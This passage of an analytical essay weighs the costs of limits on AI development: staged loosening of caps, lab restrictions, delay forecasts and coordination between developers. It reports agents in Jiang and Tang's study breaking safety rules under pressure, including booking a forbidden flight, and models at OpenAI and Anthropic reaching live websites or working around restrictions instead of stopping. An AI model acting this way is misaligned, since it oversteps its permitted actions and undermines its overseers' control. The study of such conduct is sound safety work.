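| Best results | Most come from runs that nearly reached the limit | Long runs add harm but few good results |
| Users | They move valuable work elsewhere | They rely on results that nobody has checked |
| Safety rules | The agent breaks more of them when it runs short of budget | The agent breaks them with plenty of budget left |

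A developer who suspects that a limit is too tight can loosen it gradually:

1. Write down what evidence would justify loosening the limit, and what would justify restoring it.
2. Choose a type of work where mistakes do little harm, and keep a random tenth of those jobs under the old limit.
3. Loosen the limit by one step for the rest, for example by doubling the token cap.
4. Compare the value and the harm in the two groups.
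5. Extend the looser limit to riskier work or restore the old one, and keep a new comparison group each time.

The order can follow the stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from research in a sandbox to closely monitored use by staff to release.

The developer has to choose the comparison group at random rather than let users opt in, as customers did with Anthropic's auto mode. Without such a group, a better model or an easier month of work could look like an effect of the looser limit. If users can move jobs between the groups, the developer should assign whole teams instead of single jobs.

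It takes many test runs to show that a harm is rare. If n independent runs produce no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without harm, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about three million. For harms that rare, the developer also needs an argument for why the system won't cause them.

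OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

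### When scarcity makes agents break rules

A cap can cause harm as well as prevent it if an agent skips safety checks when it runs short of time or computation. Jiang and Tang (2026) tested something close to this in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. They took existing tasks in which agents plan trips, use websites and call software tools, added a medical scenario, and imposed strict safety rules. In the high-pressure version, the easiest way to succeed involved breaking a rule, and some tasks had no permitted solution.

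In one task, the user urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but the rules forbade flying. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and decided to book a flight as an exception. When the request was not urgent, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

The table shows two scores for each model, under low and high pressure. Rule-following is the average share of the applicable rules that the agent satisfied at each step. Goal success is the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal, even if it broke a rule to do so. A justified refusal also counted as success when the task was impossible.

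| Model | Rule-following, low pressure | Rule-following, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

GPT-4o's rate of rule-breaking rose from 28.9% to 45.5%, and it also reached its goal more often. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. Their conclusion fits the results for GPT-4o and, more weakly, Llama, but the other three models became both less safe and less successful.

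Repeating the rules prominently, or asking the agent to check its own plan, barely changed GPT-4o's decline in rule-following. Keeping signs of urgency and of failing tools away from the part of the agent that makes the plan reduced Gemini's decline from 22.4 points to 12.5, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6.

This evidence about caps is indirect. The experiment combined scarce resources with urgent users and impossible tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a token limit, and all five models are old. In a preliminary test, agents also followed fewer rules when tasks ran past fifty steps, which suggests that capping task length could sometimes improve safety.

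A developer can tell which effect is larger by comparing rule-breaking in the groups with tighter and looser caps. Comparing runs that nearly reach the cap with runs that don't would be misleading, because harder tasks take longer and may also lead the agent to break rules whatever the cap. The developer can also reserve part of the budget for safety checks and treat an honest report that the agent couldn't finish as an acceptable result. METR advises telling an agent its budget, which helps it plan but might also increase the pressure, so it is worth testing the agent with and without that information.

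### What the limits of 2026 cost

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the restriction will stay until the company has stronger security, though some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. OpenAI had its strongest models try to get around the restriction and fixed the weaknesses they found. It had earlier suspended its main training for almost two weeks after a model reached the web.

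Kitson gives no estimate of the capability lost. The loss is probably small in mathematics, which doesn't require live websites, and larger for agents that have to learn to use sites that change and respond.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of the riskiest work adds about 20% to that work's computing cost, an increase OpenAI says it won't pass on to customers. If total computing power is fixed, the work itself gets about 83% as much as before, or roughly a quarter of a doubling less. At the 3.5 points per doubling that McFadyen and colleagues measured on FrontierMath, that would lower a score by about one point. In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

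Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations in October, after models took unintended actions on real websites. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean summary of that report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most cases, the model couldn't finish its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as the agents did in Jiang and Tang's experiment. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what was allowed might have prevented some of these actions.

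Anthropic's suspension may also reduce safety. Tests without live websites are less realistic, so the company may learn less about how its models will behave when customers connect them to the internet.

Anthropic's other two limits slow its research. It delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. It also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same forecasting model separately, so their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

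| Limit | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (median) | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
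| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model. But researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait causes a delay of months, not years.

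These delays postpone useful capabilities along with dangerous ones. The main stated purpose of the six-week delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and the estimate doesn't measure its effect on either. If the only purpose had been to postpone dangerous capabilities, two or three days would be a poor result for a six-week delay.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter there asks whether the pause restricts Anthropic at all, since the company might have just finished pretraining one model and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replies that somebody would probably expose such a deception. Records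 of how Anthropic had planned to use its chips would be better evidence than either guess.

### One developer or all of them

A limit costs a developer more when its rivals don't adopt it too. In an invented example, two developers each sell work worth $100 million a month and cause $10 million of expected harm. A limit reduces the value of the work by 2% and the harm by 60%. If only one developer adopts it, that developer loses a fifth of its customers to the other.

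| Monthly effect | Both adopt the limit | Only one adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost overall | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Harm prevented overall | $12.0 million | $4.8 million |
| Sales lost by each developer that adopts it | $2.0 million | $21.6 million |

The limit is worth having in both cases, because the harm it prevents outweighs the value it removes. But a developer that adopts it alone loses over ten times as much as it would if both did, mostly to its rival. Even if the law made developers pay for all the harm they caused, a developer adopting the limit alone would save only $6.8 million. If both had to adopt it, each would save $6 million and lose $2 million. The problem is smaller for limits that customers don't notice, such as Anthropic's suspension of internet access in its own tests.

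A developer can recover some of this loss if its restraint attracts good staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when recruits come because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies often then become interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whichever practice will help them get hired. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing despite such losses, but says that at other times it doesn't.

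Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. You have a reason to race if the rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you would probably hold back too. Both mutual racing and mutual restraint can last, and which one occurs depends partly on what each side expects the other to do. But a rival who doesn't believe in the risk will race anyway.

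Carlsmith also writes that a company slowing down alone can use its lead for safety work until the lead runs out. If it has no lead, it falls behind while its rivals continue to create the risks it wanted to avoid. Shared limits solve this problem, but Carlsmith warns that enforcing them between countries can concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies need predictable pacing that others can verify, rather than each deciding separately to slow down. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific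 American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

A waiting period would be easier to verify than a general promise to slow down. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new model version. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer could use the version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

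Under this proposal, the developer could keep training the model during the wait. Blocking training too would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The fingerprint proves when a version existed, but the auditor would still need access to the developer's records to confirm that nobody had used that version early.
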